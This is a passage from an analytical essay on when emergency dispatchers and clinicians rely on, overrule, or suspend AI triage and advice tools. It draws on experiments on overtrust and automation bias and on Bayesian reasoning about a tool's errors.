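Given an estimate of how often people follow advice, a service can work backwards from the error rate it will tolerate to the accuracy it needs. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, does this with a simple formula:

error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

Here reliance is the probability that a nurse follows a recommendation. In the model it increases with the tool's accuracy, but only slightly. On a moderately complex task, a tool that is 10 percentage points more accurate wins only two to three points more reliance from a novice. The model also assumes that people rely more on advice when a task is complex and less when they are experienced. It gives these minimum accuracies:

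| User and task | Error below 20% | Error below 10% | Error below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, complex task | 77.9% | 89.4% | 94.9% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 53.9% | 80.6% | 90.9% |

None of the data behind the model came from nurses. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, and assumed the effects of experience and complexity. The assumption about experience is disputable because the Ohio researchers write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The figures for novices are stable mainly because people who follow nearly all of a tool's advice make errors at about the same rate as the tool, so keeping their error rate below 10% requires an accuracy of about 90%.

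The basic formula also assumes that nurses are always right when they reject the advice. Tajima therefore tested a second version, which adds the errors they make on their own:

error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − the nurse's own accuracy)

For novices on complex tasks, this hardly changes the result, because they seldom reject advice. But in the model, experienced nurses on simple tasks follow even a perfect tool only about 57% of the time. If their own judgement is right 80% of the time, they still make errors in 8.6% of cases.

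Another variant of the model assumes that nurses catch some of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise follow. If novices on complex tasks catch half of them, the accuracy the tool needs to keep the error rate below 20% drops from 77.9% to 51.6%.

For severe errors, a service should apply the same reasoning to emergencies alone. If dispatchers accept 75% of the tool's misses and the service allows 5% of emergencies to go unrecognised, the tool may miss at most 6.7% of emergencies (5% divided by 0.75). The limit is lower if dispatchers also reject some correct "urgent" ratings. The tool in the 10,000-call example misses 8%, which is above the limit in either case.

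### Why planted errors flatter the users

In the 200-case test, one recommendation in 50 was a severe error. In use, the rate may be closer to the one in 20,000 imagined earlier. At that rate, testers would need about 600,000 ratings to see dispatchers face 30 severe errors, so in any practical test they have to plant the errors. But people are better at noticing things they meet often, so dispatchers may catch a larger share of severe errors in the test than they would in use.

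The clearest evidence comes from visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when those targets appear in 10% or fewer of the images. It cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looking for rare targets become less willing to report one, decide more quickly that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects before they stop.

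Planting extra targets can reverse some of this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, a tenth of which contained one. In another block, the researchers added 50 images and told students after each one whether they had been right. About half the students saw the extra images in one batch, and half of those images contained a T. The other students saw them scattered through the block, all with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the original 250 images, with hardly any false alarms. Later experiments showed that the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one, and suggested that it came from believing targets were common, not from the feedback alone.

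This may make planted failures useful in training, but it is a problem for a test. Dispatchers who encounter several missed heart attacks in an afternoon will probably start looking for more. They may catch far fewer on an ordinary shift, without that warning.

Judging advice is a different task from finding a letter, and the direct evidence on it is weaker. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants who saw a detailed display of the aid's reasoning rejected 76% of wrong plans from an aid that was 65% reliable, and 65% of wrong plans from one that was 90% reliable. With a plainer display, reliability made no significant difference. Even the more reliable aid made frequent mistakes, and participants learned after every mission whether it had been right, which dispatchers usually don't find out.

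Older medical work also links reliability to missed errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has usually been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is ending. It adds that people reportedly defer most when a machine advises that a case is normal. A triage tool gives this kind of advice when it misses an emergency. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that more accurate software makes clinicians less able to detect its failures. This could cancel part of the benefit of a better tool. If a new version halves the number of missed emergencies from 40 to 20, but dispatchers follow the wrong advice in 90% of those cases instead of 60%, the number that dispatchers also miss falls only from 24 to 18.

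Adding a second person may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling images in one study missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. Pooling several people's labels raised the miss rate. If each of three people independently misses a target 55% of the time, a majority of them will miss it about 57% of the time.

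A test with many planted errors probably overestimates the share of errors that dispatchers will catch in live use. It could also underestimate it, because people may try less hard when no real patient is at risk. A centre can learn more by giving one group of dispatchers a wrong rating in every 10 cases and another group one in every 100. If the second group catches a much smaller share of its errors, the rate in live use is likely to be lower still. Override logs can later help check this, but only if someone also finds out which accepted ratings were wrong.

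### Whether calibration is the right goal

All these measures require someone to know which recommendations were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration too broadly, including to decisions with no known right answer. They distinguish "small-world" problems, where the options, aims and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, where some of these are unknown or unknowable. In their example, a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, asks a tool which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance. The better decision might have been to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, but measuring whether people follow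 good advice would not show that the hiker never considered these options.

One reply is that calibration only needs a more careful definition. Guo and colleagues (2024) define reliance using statistical decision theory. They assign a value to each outcome and compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information. Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that experiments without such a framework can describe what people do but can't rigorously show that they decided badly. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but answer that this approach works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about.

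Rating a single emergency call is close to a small-world problem because the dispatcher has a few options, hospital records can later show whether the patient was in danger, and the service can set the cost ratio c. For this kind of decision, the defenders of calibration have the better argument, and testing the tool and dispatchers together can measure what matters.

The criticism applies much more to an incident commander facing a wildfire. An evacuation tool may correctly identify the fastest road out while the commander overlooks the option of telling people to shelter where they are. Nobody can replay the fire to learn which order would have saved more lives. A test for commanders could still record whether they follow bad routes the tool suggests, but experienced colleagues would also need to review which alternatives the commanders considered and why they chose as they did.

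## Deciding during the emergency whether to follow the tool

Test results describe how dispatchers handle hundreds of ratings, but during a shift a dispatcher has to decide on each call whether what she has heard justifies overruling the tool's rating.

### How much doubt is enough

Suppose the centre sets c, the number of needless dispatches it considers as bad as one missed emergency, at 50. A dispatcher should then send an ambulance if the chance of a real emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%. This threshold is the same whatever the tool recommends, so she should overrule "not urgent" if she thinks there is even a 3% chance that the patient is in danger, but overrule "urgent" only if she is more than 98% sure that the patient is safe.

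How much evidence a dispatcher needs to override a rating depends on how often that rating is wrong. In the 10,000-call example, the tool rates 9,350 calls "not urgent", and 40 of them are emergencies. Before she considers her own evidence, the chance of an emergency is therefore 0.43%, or odds of about 1 to 233. She should accept the rating unless her evidence raises those odds to at least 1 to 50. To do that, what she hears must be about 4.7 times as common in emergencies that the tool misses as in calls that it correctly clears.

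The tool also rates 650 calls "urgent", of which 460 are emergencies and 190 are not. To lower those odds to 1 to 50, the dispatcher needs evidence that is about 121 times as common in false alarms as in real emergencies. A calm voice is much weaker evidence than that, but it might be enough if the supposed patient comes to the phone and explains that a child dialled the number.

| Rating | Calls | Emergencies among them | Chance of an emergency | Evidence needed to overrule |
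|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not urgent" | 9,350 | 40 | 0.43% | 4.7 times as common in missed emergencies |
| "Urgent" | 650 | 460 | 71% | 121 times as common in false alarms |

An alarm can deserve a response even if most of the tool's alarms are false. Only about 18% of the Copenhagen tool's cardiac-arrest alerts were real, but if c is 50, that is nine times the threshold for responding, and a dispatcher who ignored the alerts because most were false would be making a mistake.

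The threshold rises when ambulances are scarce. If a flood lowers c to 10, the threshold becomes 1/11, or about 9%, and the evidence against a "not urgent" rating must be 23 times as common in missed emergencies as in calls that are truly not urgent, up from 4.7 times. Dispatchers can't do this arithmetic during a call, so the centre has to do it beforehand and give them a list of signs that justify an upgrade, with a shorter list for days when there are few ambulances.

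### What the dispatcher knows and the tool does not

A sign counts against the rating only if the tool hasn't already taken it into account. If the dispatcher has ticked the software's box for chest pain, the rating already reflects the pain, and upgrading the call for that reason alone would count it twice. If the software works only from typed answers, gasping in the background can count against the rating, and so can a third call from the same building about the same symptoms.

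Hou and colleagues write that ambulance clinicians take in bystanders' behaviour, hazards at the scene and radio traffic, among other things, and that experts can sometimes anticipate a patient's deterioration before the clinical signs are obvious. People also know how the tool got its information. A dispatcher can tell that a caller barely understands the questions, while the software may receive only a "yes" to "Is he breathing normally?" The Copenhagen tool tended to miss cardiac arrests in this situation, among others.

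Often the dispatcher has only a feeling that something is wrong. Suppose she feels uneasy about 60% of the emergencies that the tool misses and 10% of the calls that it correctly clears. Her unease is then six times as common in missed emergencies as in correctly cleared calls, and it raises the chance of an emergency to 2.5%, so she should send an ambulance. If she instead feels uneasy about 20% of the correctly cleared calls, the chance is only 1.3%, and she should accept the tool's rating unless she can find out more. A dispatcher's unease is therefore a good reason to overrule the tool only if she seldom feels it.

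Few dispatchers get enough feedback to know whether their doubts about a rating are reliable. A centre could find out by giving them a button to press when a rating bothers them and later comparing those calls with hospital records. Their ability to sense a wrong rating may also fade with disuse. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor an automated system notice failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves.

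An article in Communications of the ACM defines overtrust as underestimating the loss from a robot's mistake, the chance of a mistake, or both. The override rule uses the same two quantities. A dispatcher can accept a bad rating because she underestimates the harm from a miss or the chance that the rating is wrong.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports the best-known experiment on whether people overrule a machine in an emergency. Paul Robinette and colleagues asked volunteers in an office building to follow a robot to a conference room, without telling them that there would be an emergency. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. For half the participants in the main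 experiment, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one.

While the participants completed a survey and read an article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. Ubergizmo (2016) reported that 30 people took part, but that two stayed in the room and the researchers excluded two others for unrelated reasons.

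The researchers then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, using 16 more volunteers. In some runs the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In others it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency. Robinette told R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. All 26 in the main experiment had followed it, so 11 of the additional 16 must have done so. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

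The same group had got quite different results online, where people were less likely to choose a robot again if it had failed. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to escape from a virtual building twice and choose each time whether to use a robot guide. In the emergency version, which 129 people completed, participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Of the 60 people whose robot had failed in the first round, 31 chose it again, compared with 29 of the 30 whose robot had gone straight to the exit. In other simulations by the group, most people abandoned a robot after one poor performance.

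### Why the two results differ

Chance is an unlikely explanation, although the groups in the building were small. If people there who had seen the robot fail had been only as willing to follow it as those online (31 of 60), the probability of all 13 following it would have been about 1 in 5,000. Still, 13 out of 13 is consistent with up to 21% of such people refusing, by the bound used earlier for clean tests. The exploratory conditions show that some people will follow a robot towards a blocked room, but they had only five or six people each, too few for a useful estimate of how many would.

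Higher stakes don't easily explain the difference either. In another version of the online study, 106 people played for a $1 bonus instead of their simulated survival, and 42 of the 60 participants whose robot had failed used it again. Twenty of those 42 did not say they trusted it, and the most common reason they gave was curiosity. People online were thus less willing to return to a failed robot when they imagined that their lives depended on it. If the smoky hallway differed only in being more dangerous, participants there should have been even warier.

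The severity of the first error may matter more. In the building, the robot took a detour and then reached the right room, so its mistake only delayed participants' errand by a minute or so. In the online emergency, a failing robot either stopped in a corner away from the exit or wandered for 90 seconds when participants had only 60. Robinette and colleagues found no significant difference between these two failures and concluded that how the robot fails doesn't matter. But either failure could kill participants in the simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how people respond to a mild error.

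What participants noticed probably also affected whether they followed the robot. Wagner says in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that few of the people in the building saw the exit sign and that they focused on the robot. Online participants were asked explicitly whether they wanted the robot's help, which gave them a moment to remember its last performance. Participants in the hallway faced smoke, an alarm and a brightly lit robot with moving arms, and nobody asked them to choose. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. That may be right, but participants also rated the emergency low on realism, and people who suspect that an alarm is part of a university study may just do what the university's robot indicates.

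*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants had to choose between following a robot and following groups of people running towards another exit. Most followed the crowd. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found that people were more inclined to go against the crowd if the robot explained its directions.

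Later experiments have replicated part of the 2016 result. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports that 95% of 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit when a smoke alarm went off without warning. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a part of this research in which 12 of 14 people followed the robot. It had led those 14 to their room without a mistake, so the result confirms that people follow a robot guide in a mock emergency but does not show what they do after seeing it fail. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that repeating a physical evacuation in virtual reality produced closely matching exit choices and trust. A simulation can therefore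 reproduce behaviour in a real building, and the difference between the results of the 2016 experiment and the online maze probably comes more from the details of the situation than from the use of a screen.

The safest conclusion for an emergency service is that seeing a tool make a harmless mistake may do little to protect people from a later dangerous one. The experiments are weaker evidence about dispatchers, who are trained, sit at a desk and see many recommendations a day.

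### Wrong advice to physicians

Physicians also follow bad advice when there is no emergency. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to receive either error-free advice from a language model or advice that contained errors. All had training in AI and could choose whether to use the advice. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. On the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points.

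It is debatable how much of this gap is automation bias. AI-Rx calls it a reduction "from AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so the gap combines any harm from the errors with the benefit of the good advice. For example, if the physicians would have scored 75% alone, the good advice would account for about 10 of the 14 points. Someone who doesn't know the answer is also not necessarily biased if they accept a plausible suggestion from a usually reliable source, because they may have had no way to check it.

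AI-Rx goes further and attributes the problem to neurobiology rather than education, but a difference in diagnostic scores can't establish that. The trial also can't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group. It does show that trained physicians who were free to ignore the model still missed too many of its errors to match their colleagues' scores.

Mammogram readings provide stronger evidence of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.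 For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison also lacks readings without AI, but inexperienced radiologists working alone would very likely be right more than a fifth of the time.

Other physicians have made the opposite mistake of using too little of a model's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median score of 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

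### Random advice about whom to kill

The physicians could suppose that the advice was better than their own judgement. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

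Participants in both experiments would have done better by ignoring the robot. In the first, 135 people reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% for their initial answers to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and it disagreed with people half the time. They would have had trouble recognizing that rate as a sign of unreliability, although Holbrook and colleagues find it striking that they did not become suspicious. Someone who is right 72% of the time would agree with a 90%-accurate partner on about eight of the 12 trials, and with a random one on about six. Two extra disagreements are weak evidence, especially for people who rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves.

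When the robot disagreed with them, participants were more likely to keep an answer that was correct. Those who kept their answer had started out about 66% confident in it, compared with about 49% for those who changed theirs. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid had no more influence than a projection of it, and people still changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with an inert machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. A dispatcher's screen could plausibly have the same influence without the physical presence that the robot had in the smoky hallway.

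The task did not resemble any real military procedure, and the participants had no relevant expertise and no time limit. It also tested perception, which people may expect machines to be good at. People can be more sceptical of machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none described following it blindly.

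### Trained staff under time pressure

The most useful experiment for emergency services tested experts under a time limit. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers who treat injured patients. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. Participants heard a spoken report of the child's condition for about 90 seconds and had to decide, no later than 30 seconds after it ended, whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment.

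In three cases participants had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave one recommendation on transfusion and one on surgery after the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the synthesis and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the synthesis alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), not a significant improvement. The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't prove that adding the recommendations helped. The final answers that participants chose before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when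 they had only the synthesis, though the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of that gap arises because the 64% excludes people who later changed their answer. The rest may be due to chance or to differences between the cases.

Neither display slowed participants down, and wrong recommendations did little damage. In 31 cases, participants had reached the right answer before they saw a wrong recommendation, and they kept the right answer in 29 (a relative self-reliance of 94%). But they relied too little on correct recommendations. In 66 cases, they had reached a wrong answer before they saw a correct recommendation, and they switched in only 15 (a relative AI reliance of 23%). In a third of all decisions with recommendations, they had finished the case before the recommendation appeared.

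These results are nearly the opposite of those from the drone simulation, although people in both experiments usually made up their own minds first. Expertise probably explains much of the difference. The trauma staff were trained to make these decisions, and 12 of them said they ignored the recommendations, while the drone participants had only a glimpse to go on. An emergency service should expect its staff to rely on a tool too much when they feel unsure and too little when they feel confident.

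### Checks that fit into a call

A common proposal is that people should state their own judgement before they see the tool's. Mastrianni and colleagues report that this reduces acceptance of both right and wrong AI recommendations, which fits what their own participants did. It may also slow people down. They cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Nor does stating a judgement guarantee that people will keep to it. Participants in the drone simulation stated theirs on every trial and still gave way most of the time.

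The procedure works better with a rule for when the two judgements differ. Since misses are so much worse than needless dispatches, a centre could send an ambulance if either the dispatcher's first judgement or the tool's rating is "urgent". In the 10,000-call example, this adds at most 190 needless dispatches compared with the staff working alone. If one miss is as bad as 50 needless dispatches, the rule is worthwhile when the tool catches at least four of the 25 emergencies that the staff miss. Compared with obeying the tool, the rule adds at most 950 needless dispatches, so the staff would have to catch at least 19 of the tool's 40 misses. If they catch fewer, a dispatcher needs a more specific sign than an ordinary first impression to overrule "not urgent". A joint test can measure how many of the staff's misses the tool catches, and how many of the tool's misses the staff catch. The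 software should hide the rating until dispatchers have recorded their judgement, because the rule gives no protection if they see the rating first.

A quick independent check is most valuable when the chance of an emergency is close to the threshold. Suppose the uneasy dispatcher, whose patient has a 1.3% chance of being in danger, asks the caller to hold the phone to the patient's mouth. If the breathing she hears is five times as common in missed emergencies as in correctly cleared calls, the chance rises to about 6% and she should send an ambulance. She would learn much less by repeating a question whose answer the tool has already used. In a building, the equivalent check is to look for an exit sign before following the guide. Few people in the 2016 experiment seem to have done this.

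No study described here tested such a check in live emergency work, and the evidence for it is indirect. People follow AI suggestions less blindly when they have enough time to decide. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request, but the experiment they cite in support was about planning healthy meals. In the trauma experiment, participants who had only the synthesis were right 65% of the time if they settled on an answer after the voice had finished and 55% of the time if they did so earlier. Waiting for all the information may have helped, but the people or cases in the two groups may also have differed.

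Delay can be dangerous, so the check should apply mainly to "not urgent" ratings. After a cardiac-arrest alert, the dispatcher should start chest-compression instructions unless she already has strong evidence against an arrest, because a short check will rarely justify withholding them at a threshold of 2%.

Someone also needs clear authority to overrule the tool. Several trauma staff worried that ignoring a recommendation could bring legal consequences or make colleagues distrust them. A surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real case, because it had presumably learned from the best standards. Mastrianni and colleagues therefore call for clear policies on who is responsible and liable. These are reported worries rather than measured effects, and none of these experiments compared teams with and without a named person in charge of overrides. In one simulation,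 evacuees followed a crowd instead of the robot, which suggests that other people's behavior can outweigh a machine's guidance, but people would presumably follow a mistaken crowd too.

Because wrongly downgrading a call does more harm than wrongly upgrading one, downgrading should require more authority. Any dispatcher should be able to upgrade a "not urgent" rating without asking permission or writing a justification during the call. Cancelling an "urgent" rating requires near certainty, so a centre could reserve that decision for a named supervisor on each shift and send the ambulance while the supervisor decides.

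## Judging what one severe error shows, and whether to suspend the tool

By the next morning, the centre knows that the woman with the "not urgent" rating was having a heart attack and that the dispatcher followed the rating. The medical director has to decide whether the next shift should use the tool.

The director should first replay the call to check what the dispatcher entered. If the dispatcher ticked "no" for chest pain when the caller had said "yes", the miss is mostly evidence of a problem with the interview. If the tool had the right answers, it may be as good as the centre believed and this miss may have been bad luck. It may instead miss more emergencies of every kind than the centre believed. Or it may have a blind spot and often miss patients like this woman, but do well with everyone else.

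Bad luck explains severe errors more often than it may seem just after one happens. If a tool misses 0.3% of emergencies and a centre takes 500 emergencies a year, the chance of at least one miss that year is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or 78%. A director who withdraws any tool after its first miss will probably withdraw this one within a year, even if it performs as the tests predicted.

### How much one miss should change the estimated miss rate

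Bayesian updating is a method for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. The director starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate. She multiplies each probability by the chance that a tool with that miss rate would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start, the average of the updated probabilities has a simple formula:

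estimated miss rate = (misses + 1) / (emergencies + 2)

| Record so far | Estimate before a new miss | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 300 emergencies | 0.33% | 0.66% |
| 10 misses in 3,000 emergencies | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| 40 misses in 500 emergencies | 8.17% | 8.35% |

One miss doubles the estimated miss rate for the tool with 300 clean cases but hardly changes it for the tool with 3,000 cases. The two estimates were similar beforehand, but the second was based on more evidence. A clean record of 300 emergencies is consistent with any miss rate up to about 1%, and after the miss that limit rises to about 1.6%. The tool could therefore have had a miss rate of 0.5% all along.

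Doubling the estimate of the tool's miss rate may not change the decision about whether to suspend it. The staff in the 10,000-call example miss 5% of emergencies. After one miss in 301 emergencies, the probability that the tool misses more than 5% is about 3 in a million under the same assumptions. Although the director has good reason to think less of the tool, she has no reason yet to think that the staff would miss fewer emergencies without it.

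The size of the change also depends on the prior. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero. With that prior, the miss triples the estimate for the tool with 300 clean cases, from 0.17% to 0.50%. But if other centres with similar calls had recorded 3 misses in 1,000 emergencies, and their cases were added to the uniform prior, the estimate would rise only from 0.31% to 0.38%. Two reasonable directors can therefore disagree about how much one early miss matters. By the time the tool has handled 3,000 emergencies, the choice between the two standard priors makes almost no difference.

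### When one miss suggests a blind spot

These estimates treat all emergencies alike. Suppose that the woman's husband spoke little of the dispatcher's language, and that none of the 300 test emergencies involved a language barrier. Before the miss, the director thought there was a 5% chance that the tool had a blind spot and missed 30% of emergencies with a language barrier. If it had no blind spot, she expected it to miss 0.3% of them, the same as for other emergencies.

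A miss is 100 times as likely if the blind spot exists, so the prior odds of 1 to 19 become 100 to 19. Written as a probability:

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.003) = 0.84

One miss has raised the probability of a blind spot from 5% to 84%. The expected miss rate rises from 1.8% to about 25% for emergencies with a language barrier and stays at 0.3% for others. A dispatcher who stops accepting "not urgent" ratings for callers with a language barrier is reacting sensibly, but if she also stops accepting them for fluent callers, she gives up a tool that misses far fewer of their emergencies than her colleagues do.

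An average would hide this difference. If a tenth of emergencies involve a language barrier, the tool's expected miss rate over all emergencies rises from 0.45% to 2.8%. The tool then looks six times worse overall, although its expected miss rate hasn't changed for the nine in ten emergencies without a language barrier.

The 84% depends on guesses about the prior and the blind spot's miss rate. With a prior of 1% instead of 5%, the miss would raise the probability of a blind spot to 50%. With a 5% prior but a miss rate of 3% instead of 30%, the miss would raise the probability to only 34%.

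The director can test for a blind spot by running the tool on recordings of past emergencies that involved a language barrier. If the tool catches 10 out of 10, the probability of a blind spot falls from 84% to 13%, and if it catches 20 out of 20, the probability falls to 0.4%. A single miss among the first 10 would instead raise it to 96%. A centre that keeps suitable recordings could probably run this test within a day.

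Investigators also have to be careful about how they define the kind of call, because after any miss they can find a description that fits it: the patient was over 60, the call came on a Sunday, the caller used a mobile phone. Before the miss, nobody would have put the chance of a Sunday blind spot at 5%. If the prior was 1 in 10,000, a miss on a Sunday raises it to only about 1%, even if the blind spot would make misses 100 times as likely. A higher prior needs some support, such as a plausible mechanism or a similar failure elsewhere. A suspected blind spot for calls with language barriers has both. Software that analyses speech or typed answers depends on what the caller manages to convey, and the Copenhagen tool's misses often involved language barriers. To avoid inventing categories afterwards, a centre should list the blind spots it suspects before it starts using the tool.

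### Harm and information

How much harm an error does is separate from how much it shows about the tool. Suppose the tool rates two identical heart attacks "not urgent". One dispatcher overrules the rating and the patient lives, while another follows it and the patient dies. The tool made the same error both times, so both misses are equally strong evidence of a blind spot. A centre that investigates only the death ignores half of its evidence.

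Conversely, a death can provide little information about a tool's reliability. If a tool with 10 misses in 3,000 emergencies misses another patient, and that patient dies, its estimated miss rate rises by 0.03 percentage points. The centre still owes the family an explanation and perhaps compensation, but whether to keep the tool depends on what it is likely to do for future patients.

A death is relevant to that decision if it changes the estimate of how often a miss is fatal, because the cost ratio c depends on that estimate. If a centre finds that misses are fatal more often than it assumed, it should raise c, even if its estimate of the tool's miss rate stays the same.

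The harm an error does also affects whether the centre learns of it. If one miss in 20 is fatal and the centre hears only about the fatal ones, there are on average 20 misses for each one it knows of. The first known miss may then be the twentieth, and the earlier cases counted as clean had not been checked. The formula for the estimated miss rate works only if the centre also finds out what happened to the patients who survived.

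### Keep, restrict or suspend

Suspending a tool brings back the errors staff make without it. In the 10,000-call example, the tool's errors do about as much harm as the staff's at c = 50, so if the only choices were to keep the tool or suspend it, the decision would hardly matter.

A centre can do much better by restricting the tool, for example by letting it raise the urgency of a call but never lower it. This amounts to the earlier rule of sending an ambulance if either the dispatcher or the tool rates the call urgent. If the tool and the staff make their errors independently, both miss 8% × 5% = 0.4% of the 500 emergencies, or 2. Both raise a false alarm on 2% × 10% = 0.2% of the other 9,500 calls, or 19, so false alarms total 190 + 950 − 19 = 1,121.

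The other way is to stop using the tool for the kind of call it handles badly. In the earlier example, the tool missed 40 emergencies, and 22 of those were among the 50 emergencies with a language barrier. Suppose that a tenth of the non-emergency calls also involve a language barrier, and that staff are as accurate on calls with a language barrier as on others. If staff handle all of the calls with a language barrier and the tool rates the rest, there are about 20.5 misses and 266 false alarms.

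| Choice | Misses | False alarms | Cost at c = 50 | Cost at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool and follow it | 40 | 190 | 2,190 | 590 |
| Let it only raise urgency | 2 | 1,121 | 1,221 | 1,141 |
| Switch it off for language barriers | 20.5 | 266 | 1,291 | 471 |
| Suspend it | 25 | 950 | 2,200 | 1,200 |

On an ordinary day, with c = 50, the two restrictions do about equally well, and both are far better than keeping the tool unrestricted or suspending it. When a flood makes ambulances scarce and lowers c to 10, letting the tool raise urgency but not lower it does much worse because of the extra false alarms. Switching the tool off for one kind of call is still the best choice.

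The figure of 2 misses is probably far too low, because tools and people tend to miss the same patients. Lee and colleagues note that dispatchers struggle to recognise a patient's condition when the caller's information is ambiguous or insufficient. A tool that analyses the same call has the same problem.

Figures from Copenhagen suggest that a tool and staff can miss many of the same cases. If their errors had been independent, the tool would have caught 85% of the roughly 250 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, or about 212. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that heeding every alert would have caught only 54 more, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same calls. If the tool in the example also caught about a fifth of the staff's misses, letting it only raise urgency would leave 20 misses and a total loss of about 2,120 at c = 50, barely less than the loss from following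 the tool. The centre can run a joint test to measure how much the errors overlap before it relies on this restriction.

Suspending a tool while investigators work can also lead to deaths. Suppose the centre uses the tool that misses 0.3% of ordinary emergencies, and suspends it for a month because of the suspected language blind spot. The centre takes about 42 emergencies a month, four of which involve a language barrier. Handing those four to the staff prevents about 0.8 misses on average, but handing over the other 38 adds about 1.8, because the staff miss 5% of emergencies. A complete suspension therefore causes about one more miss than it prevents, while restricting the tool to calls without a language barrier prevents the 0.8 and adds none.

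A complete suspension makes more sense when investigators can't tell which calls the problem affects, for example after a software update that may have changed every rating. It also makes sense when the tool was never much better than the staff, because the centre loses little by switching it off.

### A stopping rule chosen in advance

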